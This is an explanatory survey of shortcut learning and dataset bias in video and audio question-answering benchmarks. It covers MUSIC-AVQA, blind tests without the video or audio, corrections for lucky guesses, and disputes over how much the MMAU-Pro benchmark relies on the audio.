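# Shortcuts and dataset bias in video and audio question answering, and the test splits that expose them

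## How question-answering models are trained, and what a shortcut is

In video question answering, a model answers questions about a video clip. Audio-visual question answering (AVQA) adds the soundtrack, so the answer may depend on what is visible, what is audible, or how the two relate. Researchers train neural networks on large collections of clips with questions and known answers, then score the networks on questions not used in training. They usually take a high score as a sign that the network can interpret video and sound.

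Suppose most training questions of the form "Is the violin playing?" have the answer "yes". A model can then learn to answer "yes" to every question of that form. It will be right about most clips but wrong about every clip in which the violin is silent, and the average score won't show this difference. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Look, Listen, and Answer* that models that answer questions about music videos had memorised a link between the words "Is" and "Playing" and the answer "Yes".

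### Three answer formats

Datasets use one of three answer formats. With a closed answer list, the model picks from one fixed set of words for every question. In multiple choice, each question has its own small set of options. In free text, the model writes its own answer, and a person or a second language model judges whether it matches the reference. The term "open-ended" can mean either the closed list, as in older AVQA papers, or free text, as in recent papers on language models.

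A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is given answer options. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same questions from EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person video, with and without the options. The model got 80.6% right with the options, but without them two judge models accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers. When another model matched each free-text answer to the nearest option, 73.9% matched the correct one. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from wording and strict judging, though a vague answer can also match the correct option just because the alternatives fit worse.

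### MUSIC-AVQA

Much of the work on shortcuts in AVQA uses one closed-list dataset, MUSIC-AVQA. *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset, which has 45,867 question-answer pairs about 9,288 videos of musical performances, covering 22 instruments. About four fifths of the videos are real recordings from YouTube. The researchers synthesised the rest to get more varied combinations of sights and sounds.

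The questions vary little for such a large dataset. Annotators wrote them by filling in 33 templates, and Ma and colleagues counted a vocabulary of only 93 words. There are 42 possible answers: 22 objects, 12 counts, 6 locations, "yes" and "no". Some questions concern only the sound and some only the picture, but most are audio-visual. To answer "Which clarinet makes the sound first?", for example, a model has to find the clarinets in the picture and work out which one played first.

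Li and colleagues put the accuracy of random choice at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. That is a very low bar, since anything that can tell a yes/no question from a counting question gets half the yes/no questions right by tossing a coin. Unequal answer frequencies raise the bar further. Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, counted the answers template by template. They classed a template as biased if one answer made up more than 60% of the total for a yes/no question, or more than 50% where there were more than two possible answers. Fifteen of the 33 templates qualified, including these:

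| Question template | What it asks about | Commonest answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sound from the instrument in the video? | sound and picture | yes | 90% |
| Are there (instrument) and (instrument) sounds? | sound | yes | 78.8% |
| Is there (instrument) in the entire video? | picture | yes | 78.4% |
| Is there a (instrument) sound? | sound | yes | 76.0% |
| Which (instrument) makes the sound first/last? | sound and picture | simultaneously | 74% |
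| Where is the performance? | picture | indoor | 72.6% |

Some of this skew comes from the choice of videos. Solos and duets make up 86.5% of the real recordings, which helps explain why "1" and "2" account for 91% of the answers to questions about how many types of instrument are visible. Some of it probably comes from the question writers, who tend to ask about an instrument that is present.

### How a model combines question, frames and sound

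The network that Li and colleagues published with the dataset is a classifier, meaning that it gives each of the 42 answers a score. It cuts the video into one-second segments. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, turns the frames into vectors (lists of numbers), and VGGish, an audio network, does the same for the sound. A third network, an LSTM, processes the question word by word and produces a question vector, f_q. Attention weights then emphasise the image regions that match the sound and the seconds that match the question. The network merges the weighted sound and picture into a single vector, f_av, and multiplies it by the question vector, element by element:

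e = f_av ∘ f_q

A last layer converts e into 42 logits, the unnormalised scores, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities that sum to one.

This arithmetic doesn't require the answer to depend on the video. If training leaves f_av nearly the same for every clip, e still changes with the question, and the last layer can predict an answer from the question alone.

Newer systems use a language model to combine the video, audio and question. Dehdashti (2026), in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B*, connected the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images. Eight frames become about 1,200 tokens, the units a language model processes. The music becomes another 32 or 64, and the question, which a synthetic voice speaks aloud, becomes about 50 per second of speech. The model combines all these tokens in one sequence through self-attention,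 which lets each token's representation draw on other tokens, and then generates the answer as text. Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B has no component that explicitly tracks where and when things happen, although You, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Music Audio-Visual Question Answering Requires Specialized Multimodal Designs*, had argued from a survey of about forty systems that music questions call for such components.

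It averaged 96.0% over three training runs, on the 7,402 test questions whose videos were still available. The best earlier result that Dehdashti lists is 83.5%, on the full test set. The benchmark has about five questions per video, and its official split puts some of a video's questions in the training set and others in the test set, so both scores measure success on new questions more than on new videos. They also can't show which rule produced the right answers.

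### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its general name. Researchers had previously used other labels, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The paper treated these as one phenomenon and illustrated it with a toy experiment in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location.

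Shape, size and location all predicted the label in those training pictures. If the test pictures follow the same pattern, all three rules score well and test results can't distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use the word shortcut only for rules that work on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In question answering, the most important difference is in how often each answer occurs. A test set is in-distribution if its answer frequencies match those of the training set, and out-of-distribution if they differ.

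A shortcut is a rule a model uses that gives right answers on a dataset without the reasoning that the question's author intended. Dataset bias is a regularity in how people collected or wrote a dataset that makes a shortcut work. It is a property of the data, so the 76% share of "yes" answers to "Is there a (instrument) sound?" is a bias whether or not anyone trains a model on them. A language prior is the information that the wording of a question or its options carries about the likely answer, without any video or audio. Grounding means basing an answer on the parts of the video or audio that bear on the question. It applies to individual answers, so a model can ground its answer about one clip and guess about the next.

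In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questions that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered correctly without the video. One asks what a person descending a cliff relies on for support, and the answer is a rope. Another asks where someone is pouring cooking oil. The answer is the wok, and the alternatives are the sink, the floor and the counter. A model doesn't need skewed training answers to get these right, because ordinary, correct knowledge of climbing and cooking is enough. Relying on that knowledge is still a shortcut, because the question is about this particular climber, who might have been on a ladder, and the model would have answered "a rope" either way. The dataset bias lies in how the questions are written, since they ask about ordinary events and offer implausible alternatives.

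A model can also use the video and still fail to ground its answer in the relevant part. Suppose the question is what a man does after he puts down his guitar. The model answers "drinks" because a frame from before he started playing shows a glass in his hand, and he does drink afterwards. The answer is correct and doesn't come from a language prior, but the model took it from the wrong frame. Grounded video question answering is meant to catch such cases by also requiring the model to identify the relevant segment of video. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) explains that on the NExT-GQA benchmark, an answer counts only if it is correct and at least half of the chosen segment falls inside the evidence people marked, a fraction called IoP.

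The stricter rule lowers scores considerably. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports 32.1% by this measure for its 7-billion-parameter model, while versions of the same method on two other language models get 72.8% and 75.6% of the answers right when the segment doesn't count. These figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the rule's effect, but a model can clearly answer correctly without locating the right segment. The measure also relies on the segment a model reports, so a model might score poorly because it is bad at giving times, even if it used the right frames.

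The hardest case is a prior that is true of the world. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, worked with questions about photographs and pointed out that roses really are mostly red. The imbalance remained in a version of their dataset whose makers had already smoothed the answer frequencies. A model that answers "red" to every question about a rose's colour will also do well on new photographs, so the kind of test Geirhos and colleagues have in mind exposes it only if the test includes roses of other colours. Kervadec and colleagues therefore define out-of-distribution answers as those that are rare for the thing in question, such as blue for a rose or red for a violet. The top row of the MUSIC-AVQA table arguably shows such a prior, since the sound in a real music video usually does come from the instrument on screen.

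A model can reasonably use a true prior without taking a shortcut, as long as it also uses the evidence in the clip. If 80% of "Is the violin playing?" questions have the answer "yes", the odds of "yes" before any evidence are 4 to 1. If the clip then contains evidence that is ten times more likely when the violin is silent than when it is playing, the odds become 4 to 10, and "no" is the better answer, with a probability of about 71%. A model that combines prior and evidence in this way is grounding its answer, even if the prior decides the answer when the picture is blurry. A model that takes a shortcut keeps the odds at 4 to 1 whatever the clip contains.

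### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over the training questions. The unit is the nat. Take 100 questions of the form "Is X playing?", of which 80 have the answer "yes", and a model that ignores the video and gives "yes" the same probability p every time. Its loss is

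L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. At p = 0.8, it is 0.50 nats, the lowest value the formula can reach. The model has cut its loss by more than a quarter without using any frames. If it always picks the likelier answer, it also scores 80%.

With 42 possible answers, the question's wording accounts for even more of the reduction in loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 42 starts at a loss of 3.74 nats. Learning that these questions take "yes" or "no" lowers it to 0.69, which is legitimate, since anyone who understands the question knows this. Learning the 80:20 ratio lowers it to 0.50, and the model needs the video or the sound only to reduce the loss further.

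A model that uses the video can still reach a lower loss, because perfect use of it would bring the loss to zero, but the link between wording and answer is easier to learn. For each question, training pushes the score for "yes" (relative to "no") in proportion to the gap between the right answer, counted as 1 or 0, and p. At p = 0.5, the 80 "yes" questions each push up by 0.5 and the 20 "no" questions each push down by 0.5. The questions share almost all their words, so the net upward push directly strengthens the link between that wording and "yes". At p = 0.8 the pushes cancel, with 80 times 0.2 up and 20 times 0.8 down. From there the model can improve only by finding something in the clips that separates the 20 from the 80, and the total size of the pushes has fallen from 50 to 32. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once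 they have a simple predictor.

This is only a tendency. Li and colleagues' network scored 72% with all its inputs, and a version that received only the question scored 54%, so the full network did use some information from the clips.

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve language models after their initial training, doesn't remove the incentive. In the method that Zhang and colleagues use, the model produces several responses to a question, each response gets a reward, and training strengthens the ones that beat the group's average:

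advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and six of eight responses are right. Each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58, whether the model got the answer from the frames or from the wording of the question. If all eight are right, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Guessing is therefore strengthened by questions where a guess is often, but not always, right.

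Many training questions may allow a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the text of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set of video and image questions, and it answered 30.9% of them correctly. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses among the options, so the share of questions that can be worked out from the text is probably smaller, although a lucky guess also earns the full reward in training.

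## Answering video questions without the video

The most direct way to find out how much of a score comes from shortcuts is to ask the same questions without the video. In this blind test, the model gets the question and any answer options, but no frames or sound. If it still beats chance, it must be using the text or something it learned in training.

Researchers first met this problem in questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that early models relied more on the question than on the image. To counter this, they paired each question with two similar images that have different answers. For example, the question "Is the dog asleep?" might come with one photograph of a sleeping dog and another of a similar dog awake. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right. A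 benchmark without such pairs needs a blind test to measure how well models can answer from the wording alone.

### The blind test and its variants

Piercy and colleagues ran several versions of the test on six multiple-choice benchmarks, all with Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the no-video version, they sent only the question and options. In the black-video version, they also sent a silent black clip as long as the original. In the no-question version, they sent only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter, to test whether a model can benefit from some letters being right more often than others. They also tried five simple rules that use no model, such as picking the longest option or the one sharing the most words with the question, and reported the best rule for each benchmark.

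| Benchmark | Chance | Best rule, no model | No question | No video | Black video | Full input | Retained headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 40.3% | 42.5% | 86.7% | 30.4% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 24.4% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 84.1% | 26.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 37.7% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 74.7% | 32.4% |
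| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 82.6% | 12.2% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 12.4% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The no-question scores are all close to chance, so Gemini's advantage over chance without the video comes from the words, not the position of the right answer. Simple rules capture part of that advantage, beating chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. These figures slightly overstate how well the rules work, because nobody would know in advance which rule to use. Without the video, Gemini beats the rules by another 10.8 points on average, which probably requires some understanding of what the questions mean. Giving Gemini a black clip instead of no video changes the score by at most 4.1 points.

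Rules that ignore the video can be hard to beat. *Speak When You See It* (2026) covers a related task, in which an assistant follows a person through a procedure, confirms each completed step and warns of mistakes. On one of its two benchmarks, rules based on elapsed time, the instruction text and training-data statistics did at least as well as all twelve models tested. The rules had an advantage because the models weren't trained on that data, but the models' scores are still not evidence that they were following the action.

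### Correcting for lucky guesses

Gemini scores 47.6% on EgoSchema without the video and 80.6% with it. The ratio of these scores, 59%, counts lucky guesses as skill that Gemini retains without the video. On QBench-Video, random guessing would score 37.3%, which is half of Gemini's 74.7% with the video.

To take out the guesses, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If c is the chance level, its accuracy a is

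a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For EgoSchema, c is 0.2. Without the video, k is 0.276 / 0.8, or 34.5%. With the video, it is 0.606 / 0.8, or 75.8%. When the blind share is divided by the full share, the 1 − c cancels, which leaves the retained headroom:

(blind accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance) = (47.6 − 20) / (80.6 − 20) = 45.5%

Retained headroom averages 29% over the six benchmarks, while the raw ratio averages 51%. QBench-Video looks worst by raw ratio, at 66%, but EgoSchema looks worst after the correction because it has the most retained headroom. Perception Test has a raw ratio of 46% but retained headroom of 12%.

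Retained headroom can mislead when the full score is itself close to chance, so it helps to know its two parts. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, reported them separately for questions about traffic accidents. Their Blind Gap is blind accuracy minus chance, and their Visual Gain is accuracy with the video minus blind accuracy. Retained headroom is the Blind Gap divided by the sum of the two. These are the averages for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

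| Benchmark | Blind Gap (points) | Visual Gain (points) | Retained headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 5.9 | 11.8 | 33% |
| AccidentBench | 4.7 | 3.1 | 60% |
| VRU-Accident | 21.9 | 15.7 | 58% |
| MM-AU | 33.3 | −4.6 | 116% |

AccidentBench and VRU-Accident have nearly the same retained headroom, but for different reasons. In VRU-Accident, the wording reveals a lot about the answers. On AccidentBench, the models barely beat chance even with the video, so retained headroom is a ratio of two small numbers.

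On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. Every question in it is "What is the cause of the accident?", the wrong options come from other types of accident, and one stock phrase is the right answer 234 times. When Korkut and colleagues raised the number of frames for one model from 8 to 64 and then 256, its accuracy fell each time. The video did affect the models' answers, since a model that ignored it would score the same with and without it, but it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

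### Which questions models can answer blind

Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models the text of three benchmarks: VideoMME, which is general, and VideoMMMU and MMVU, which test expert and college-level subjects. A selection of the blind scores:

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
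| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2% | 29.8% | 48.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B can't process images at all. It still scores higher on VideoMME than Video-LLaVA, an older video model, which gets 39.9% with the video.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40–60% of the questions in these benchmarks can be answered from the text alone. That is probably too high, because they count lucky guesses as correct answers. By the formula for k, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 58.2% on VideoMME corresponds to answering about 44% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-5's 48.2% corresponds to about 31%.

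They found four common kinds of text-answerable question, all of which occur in VideoMME:

- The wording points to the answer. One option is "on the back of a Spider-Man who has four robotic arms", while others are as vague as "in a factory".
- General knowledge is enough, as with the climber's rope.
- Only one option is plausible, as with the cooking oil and the wok.
- The model imagines a scene that happens to match the video. In one case, it answers that a man is angry because a woman called him "moonpie".

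This last kind is hard to distinguish from luck or memorization. A character in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* famously objects to that nickname, so the model may have memorized the scene. General knowledge is the largest group in VideoMMMU and MMVU, as expected from their subjects.

Blind accuracy can vary widely within one benchmark. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 2,023 questions about training videos for dementia carers. Without any frames, Qwen3-VL-32B got 100% on questions about clinical safety, which ask what a carer should do in principle. It got 94% on questions about a person's attributes, because the wording names the attribute. It got 50%, which is chance, on questions about whether the carer in the clip responded appropriately.

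The questions about appropriate responses work like Goyal and colleagues' image pairs. Most of the source videos show an incident twice, once with a common but unhelpful response and once with the response experts recommend, and the question is the same for both. The 50% from the run without frames shows that the pairs left no useful clue in the text. It doesn't support Sheikholeslami and colleagues' inference that the model can't recognise whether a carer followed the training, because no one could answer those questions without watching the videos.

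Questions about images vary as much in how far they depend on the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared answers with and without the image on ten datasets. The image added about 1 point of accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, but 77 points on DocVQA, which requires reading a document.

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks to check whether such weaknesses are typical. They count a benchmark as broken if a system with restricted input comes within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Thirty-five benchmarks broke without any video frames: 17 on the options alone, 13 when Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 5 also had the question, and 5 when a system could use other questions from the same benchmark. The share that broke without frames rose from 19% of benchmarks released up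 to 2024 to 34% of those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that it rose because language models now write or refine many of the questions.

This is a lenient standard, because a benchmark can pass even if a model can guess many of the answers from the wording. EgoSchema would pass easily on Piercy and colleagues' figures, since its full score is 33 points above its blind score. The comparison can also be too harsh, because the two scores may come from different models. A blind Claude Opus 5 could match Gemini 3.5 Flash with frames just because it has more background knowledge.

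### When a blind score is too low

A low blind score doesn't always mean that a benchmark needs the video. VideoMME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video, and took this as a sign that its questions were robust. But random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model can't have been answering normally. Zhang and colleagues found that it often refused to answer. When they told it to make its best guess, it scored 41.4%.

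In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions when it wasn't given the image. Counting these responses as wrong answers would make the dataset look much more dependent on images than it is.

The scoring software can cause a similar error. On one blind run of QBench-Video, the benchmark's official scorer gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3%, while a more tolerant scorer gave the same answers 50.8%. Piercy and colleagues traced the difference to format, because 562 of the 868 answers were letters in brackets, which the official scorer rejects.

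### What a high blind score proves

A high blind score shows that many questions don't require the video, but the reason isn't clear from the score alone. The model may have useful knowledge of the world, the questions may be badly written, or the model may have memorised test items during training.

Some questions can clearly be answered without the video because of how they are written. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) replaced the video frames in the MVBench benchmark with a black screen. Accuracy was 86% on questions about scene transitions but only 28% on questions about changes of state. The correct answer letters were more unevenly spread in the change-of-state questions, so guessing a common letter can't explain the difference. According to Lee, accuracy was higher on the scene-transition questions because they describe the very thing they ask about.

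Memorisation is harder to check, because developers of commercial models rarely reveal their training data. Piercy and colleagues make no claim about it, but they had annotators recheck LVBench's answer key, and 94 of the corrections changed which of the existing options was marked correct. A model that had memorised the published key should lose points under the corrected one, but Gemini's blind score rose slightly, from 40.7% to 41.8%. This is a small piece of evidence that Gemini had not memorised LVBench's answers, though it could still remember the videos or text about them.

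A high blind score also doesn't prove that a model ignores the video when it has one. Qwen3-VL-32B seems to ignore it, since it scored 83.6% without frames and 80.4% with 32 frames on 297 of the DementiaCare-Bench questions. But Sheikholeslami and colleagues had also sorted the questions by how much input GPT-4o needed to answer them. They called a question text-answerable only if GPT-4o answered it correctly without frames in all five runs, with the options reordered each time, which makes passing by luck unlikely.

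| What GPT-4o needed | Qwen3-VL-32B, no frames | Qwen3-VL-32B, 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Frames, in any order | 20.9% | 69.6% |
| Frames in the right order | 55.3% | 72.7% |

The frames helped a great deal on questions that couldn't be answered from the text alone, but they hurt on text-answerable questions. Text-answerable questions make up the largest part of the set, so the losses on them cancelled out the gains in the average. A model can therefore use the video heavily and still have an overall Visual Gain near zero.

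In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) asked about the steps in cooking videos but supplied a blank ten-second clip. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the option to abstain. People abstained every time, GPT-5-nano 56.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 9.3%, so Gemini appears far more likely to answer from the text.

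The models then watched real clips with the steps rearranged, so that the usual order of a recipe gave the wrong answer. Gemini got 69.1% and GPT-5-nano 24.5%. Gemini guessed about blank clips much more often, but it was also much better at following real ones. The usual order still affected its answers, since 68.1% of its errors across the blank, rearranged and unrelated clips were the answer that order would suggest. Guessing about a blank clip is a fault, especially if a user relies on the answer, but it poorly predicts how a model handles a real video.

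Comparing blind and full scores can also show that one model's lead over another comes from the video. Lee reports that InternVL2-8B was more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B on MVBench with the real clips (p = 0.0003), but that the difference was not statistically significant with a black screen (p = 0.53). Both models did about equally well from the text alone, so InternVL2-8B's lead most likely came from using the frames better.

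### Whether stronger models gain more from text than from video

Blind scores have risen with newer and larger models. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score without video rose from 53.3% to 58.2% on VideoMME and from 52.7% to 61.1% on VideoMMMU. Zhang and colleagues also compared full scores for these two models and for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They report that the gain from the video often stayed flat or fell, and conclude that much of the apparent progress in video understanding is progress in language.

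Part of that pattern results from how Visual Gain is calculated. Suppose an older model scores 50% blind and 90% with the video, and a newer one scores 60% and 95%. The Visual Gain falls from 40 points to 35, even though the newer model makes half as many errors with the video. When scores with the video are close to 100%, they can't rise much further, so a higher blind score reduces the gain. A fairer measure divides the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 100% minus the blind score. In this example, that measure rises from 40/50, or 80%, to 35/40, or 87.5%.

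Other comparisons are mixed. In Korkut and colleagues' tests, InternVL 3.5 beat its predecessor, InternVL 2.5, by 8.2 points on MM-AU without the video but by only 0.5 points with it. On MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, InternVL 3.5 scored 0.5 points lower than InternVL 2.5 without the video and 2.4 points higher with it.

The gain also depends on how a system handles the video. On the benchmark in *SENRI* (2026), where chance is 25%, Qwen3.8-27B scored 34.6% from the question and options alone and 41.0% when it received the video directly. The same model reached 50.4% with software that stores information from the video and retrieves what seems relevant. This raised its Visual Gain from 6.4 to 15.8 points and lowered its retained headroom from 60% to 38%.

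Newer models do not always score higher blind. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on questions about images. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna got 54.3% without the image and 88.4% with it, almost the same as the much older Qwen2.5-7B, at 54.2% and 88.3%. GPT-4.1, also older, had a higher blind score than either, at 59.6%. The increase that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be largest on benchmarks such as VideoMMMU, where a model that knows more about the subject can answer more questions without the video.

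## Answering audio questions without the audio

An audio-language model is a language model that also accepts sound. Developers usually start from a trained text model, add an encoder that turns recordings into vectors, and train the combination on recordings paired with text. The system keeps much of the text model's knowledge, so it can often answer a question about a recording without the audio. For example, MMAU, a widely used benchmark about speech, music and other sounds, includes a question about the source of "the moo sound", which anyone who knows the word "moo" can answer.

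### With audio, without it, and before audio training

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, measured how far such questions raise scores. They tested eight models on 1,000 questions from MMAU, the 1,000 questions of MMAR, which emphasises reasoning in several steps, and MMAU-Pro, a larger successor to MMAU. Each model answered once with the recording and once with only the text. The researchers also gave the text to the language model that each system was built on, as it was before audio training. These are the averages for multiple-choice questions, with retained headroom calculated as for video:

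| Benchmark | Chance | Original text model | No audio | Full audio | Raw ratio | Retained headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0% | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 25.0% | 30.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 72% | 42% |

Foo and colleagues report only the raw ratio, which is higher on all three benchmarks because it includes lucky guesses. The corrected figure for MMAR may still be too high, because *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts chance accuracy on MMAR at 29.3%, which would cut the retained headroom to 18%.

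Individual models also differ greatly, which the averages don't show. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 60.9% without audio and 75.0% with it, retaining 72% of its headroom. DeSTA-2.5 scores 28.1% without audio and 65.2% with it, retaining 8%. Both models answered the same questions, so retained headroom depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

Audio training seems to be part of the reason models can answer audio questions without the audio. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B share a text model, which scores 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 48.7%, while Audio Flamingo 3 scores more than 15 points above the text model. Audio Flamingo 3 may have learned from similar training questions what right answers tend to look like, though Foo and colleagues didn't test this.

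### Why silence is not the same as no audio

Many researchers run their blind tests with a silent recording, but Foo and colleagues left the audio out altogether. A silent recording can still change the answer, because the encoder turns silence into vectors as it does any other sound. Silence is also evidence, since a silent clip counts against every option when the question is which animal is calling.

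In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) measured how silent audio affects models' answers to written problems that need no audio. When they added five seconds of silence to grade-school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B stayed at 79.15%, but 10.2% of its answers changed, in equal numbers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Phi-4-Multimodal lost 2.6 points on science questions, and 15.7% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Longer silences had larger effects.

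Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% when He, Du and colleagues gave it 30 seconds of silence and 48.7% when Foo and colleagues gave it no audio. On MMAR, however, it scored 32.4% with silence and 41.3% without audio, while Qwen2-Audio scored higher with silence (33.1%) than without audio (26.0%). Differences in prompts and scoring could explain some of these gaps, but silence is clearly a rough substitute for removing the audio.

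### How much of the recording a model needs

A model can need the audio without needing all of it. Foo and colleagues cut each recording into two, three, four or five equal parts and asked the question about each part separately. They then sorted the questions by which runs gave the right answer:

| Category | Full audio | No audio | Parts of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | right | right | not considered |
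| Fragment-sufficient | right | wrong | at least one right |
| Cross-segment | right | wrong | all wrong |
| Audio-harmful | wrong | right | not considered |
| Unsolvable | wrong | wrong | not considered |

Questions that need audio, either fragment-sufficient or cross-segment, make up 29.1% of MMAU, 30.4% of MMAR and 22.2% of MMAU-Pro. Only 4.2%, 3.0% and 4.0% of these, respectively, are cross-segment, and Foo and colleagues conclude that very few questions require the whole recording.

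Those percentages are probably too low, because a single lucky answer makes a question fragment-sufficient. A model that guessed at random among four options, separately for each part, would be right on at least one of five parts 76% of the time. Cutting a recording in all four ways gives 14 parts and raises that chance to 98%. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so luck helps them less, but a correct answer from one part still doesn't establish that the part contained enough information.

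Average accuracy on the parts is better evidence because it includes both lucky and unlucky guesses. On MMAU's music questions, the models averaged 65.9% with the full recording, 64.6% with half of it and 47.1% with none, so half the recording provided 93% of the accuracy gained from the full audio. On speech questions, the averages were 67.2%, 57.5% and 39.5%, so half the recording provided only 65% of the gain. This is probably because an instrument or genre is often recognisable throughout a piece, while a speaker may say the crucial words only once.

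### Whether MMAU-Pro resists text-only models

Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) designed the *MMAU-Pro* benchmark to make guessing from the text harder. Experts wrote its 5,305 questions and their wrong options by hand, with up to ten options per question. The researchers concluded that MMAU-Pro "cannot be solved through language priors alone". That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the 42% retained headroom in Foo and colleagues' results.

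The two papers roughly agree on models that have had no audio training. Kumar and colleagues' five text-only models averaged about 11 points above chance on MMAU and 4 points above it on MMAU-Pro. In Foo and colleagues' tests, the original text models were 12.4 points above chance on MMAU and 3.6 points above it on MMAU-Pro. The text of the questions therefore helps an ordinary text model less on MMAU-Pro than on MMAU.

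Scores for individual models are much less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 16.3% on MMAU-Pro in Kumar and colleagues' test and 31.2% in Foo and colleagues', while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 32.9% and 20.3%. The lower score for each model is below chance, which suggests refusals or scoring problems. The scoring methods differ. Kumar and colleagues use another model to match each response to the option closest in meaning, so even a refusal can be matched to an option. Foo and colleagues extract the chosen answer with a text pattern, use Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the response if that fails, and count only multiple-choice questions.

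The real disagreement is about models that have had audio training. Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with random noise and got these results, where chance is 23.4%:

| Model | Noise | Real audio | Retained headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.2% | 51.7% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 34.9% | 38.7% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.3% | 46.1% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.6% | 52.2% | 25% |

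They took the drops as evidence that the questions contain few language cues. The Qwen results fit that reading, but Audio Flamingo 3 scores only 4.5 points higher with the real recordings than with noise. One model scoring this well on noise is enough to show that many of the questions can be answered from the text.

Increasing the number of options to ten also does less than the drop in accuracy suggests. On 177 questions, going from three options to ten lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 51.4% to 37.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 43.5% to 38.9%, but chance accuracy fell from 33.3% to 10%. After correction for guessing, the share of questions that Audio Flamingo 3 could answer rose from 27% to 31%, and Qwen's rose from 15% to 32%. The extra options usefully reduced lucky guesses but didn't otherwise make the questions harder. Because the models had the audio in both versions, the comparison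 can't show whether more options stop a model from answering from the text alone.

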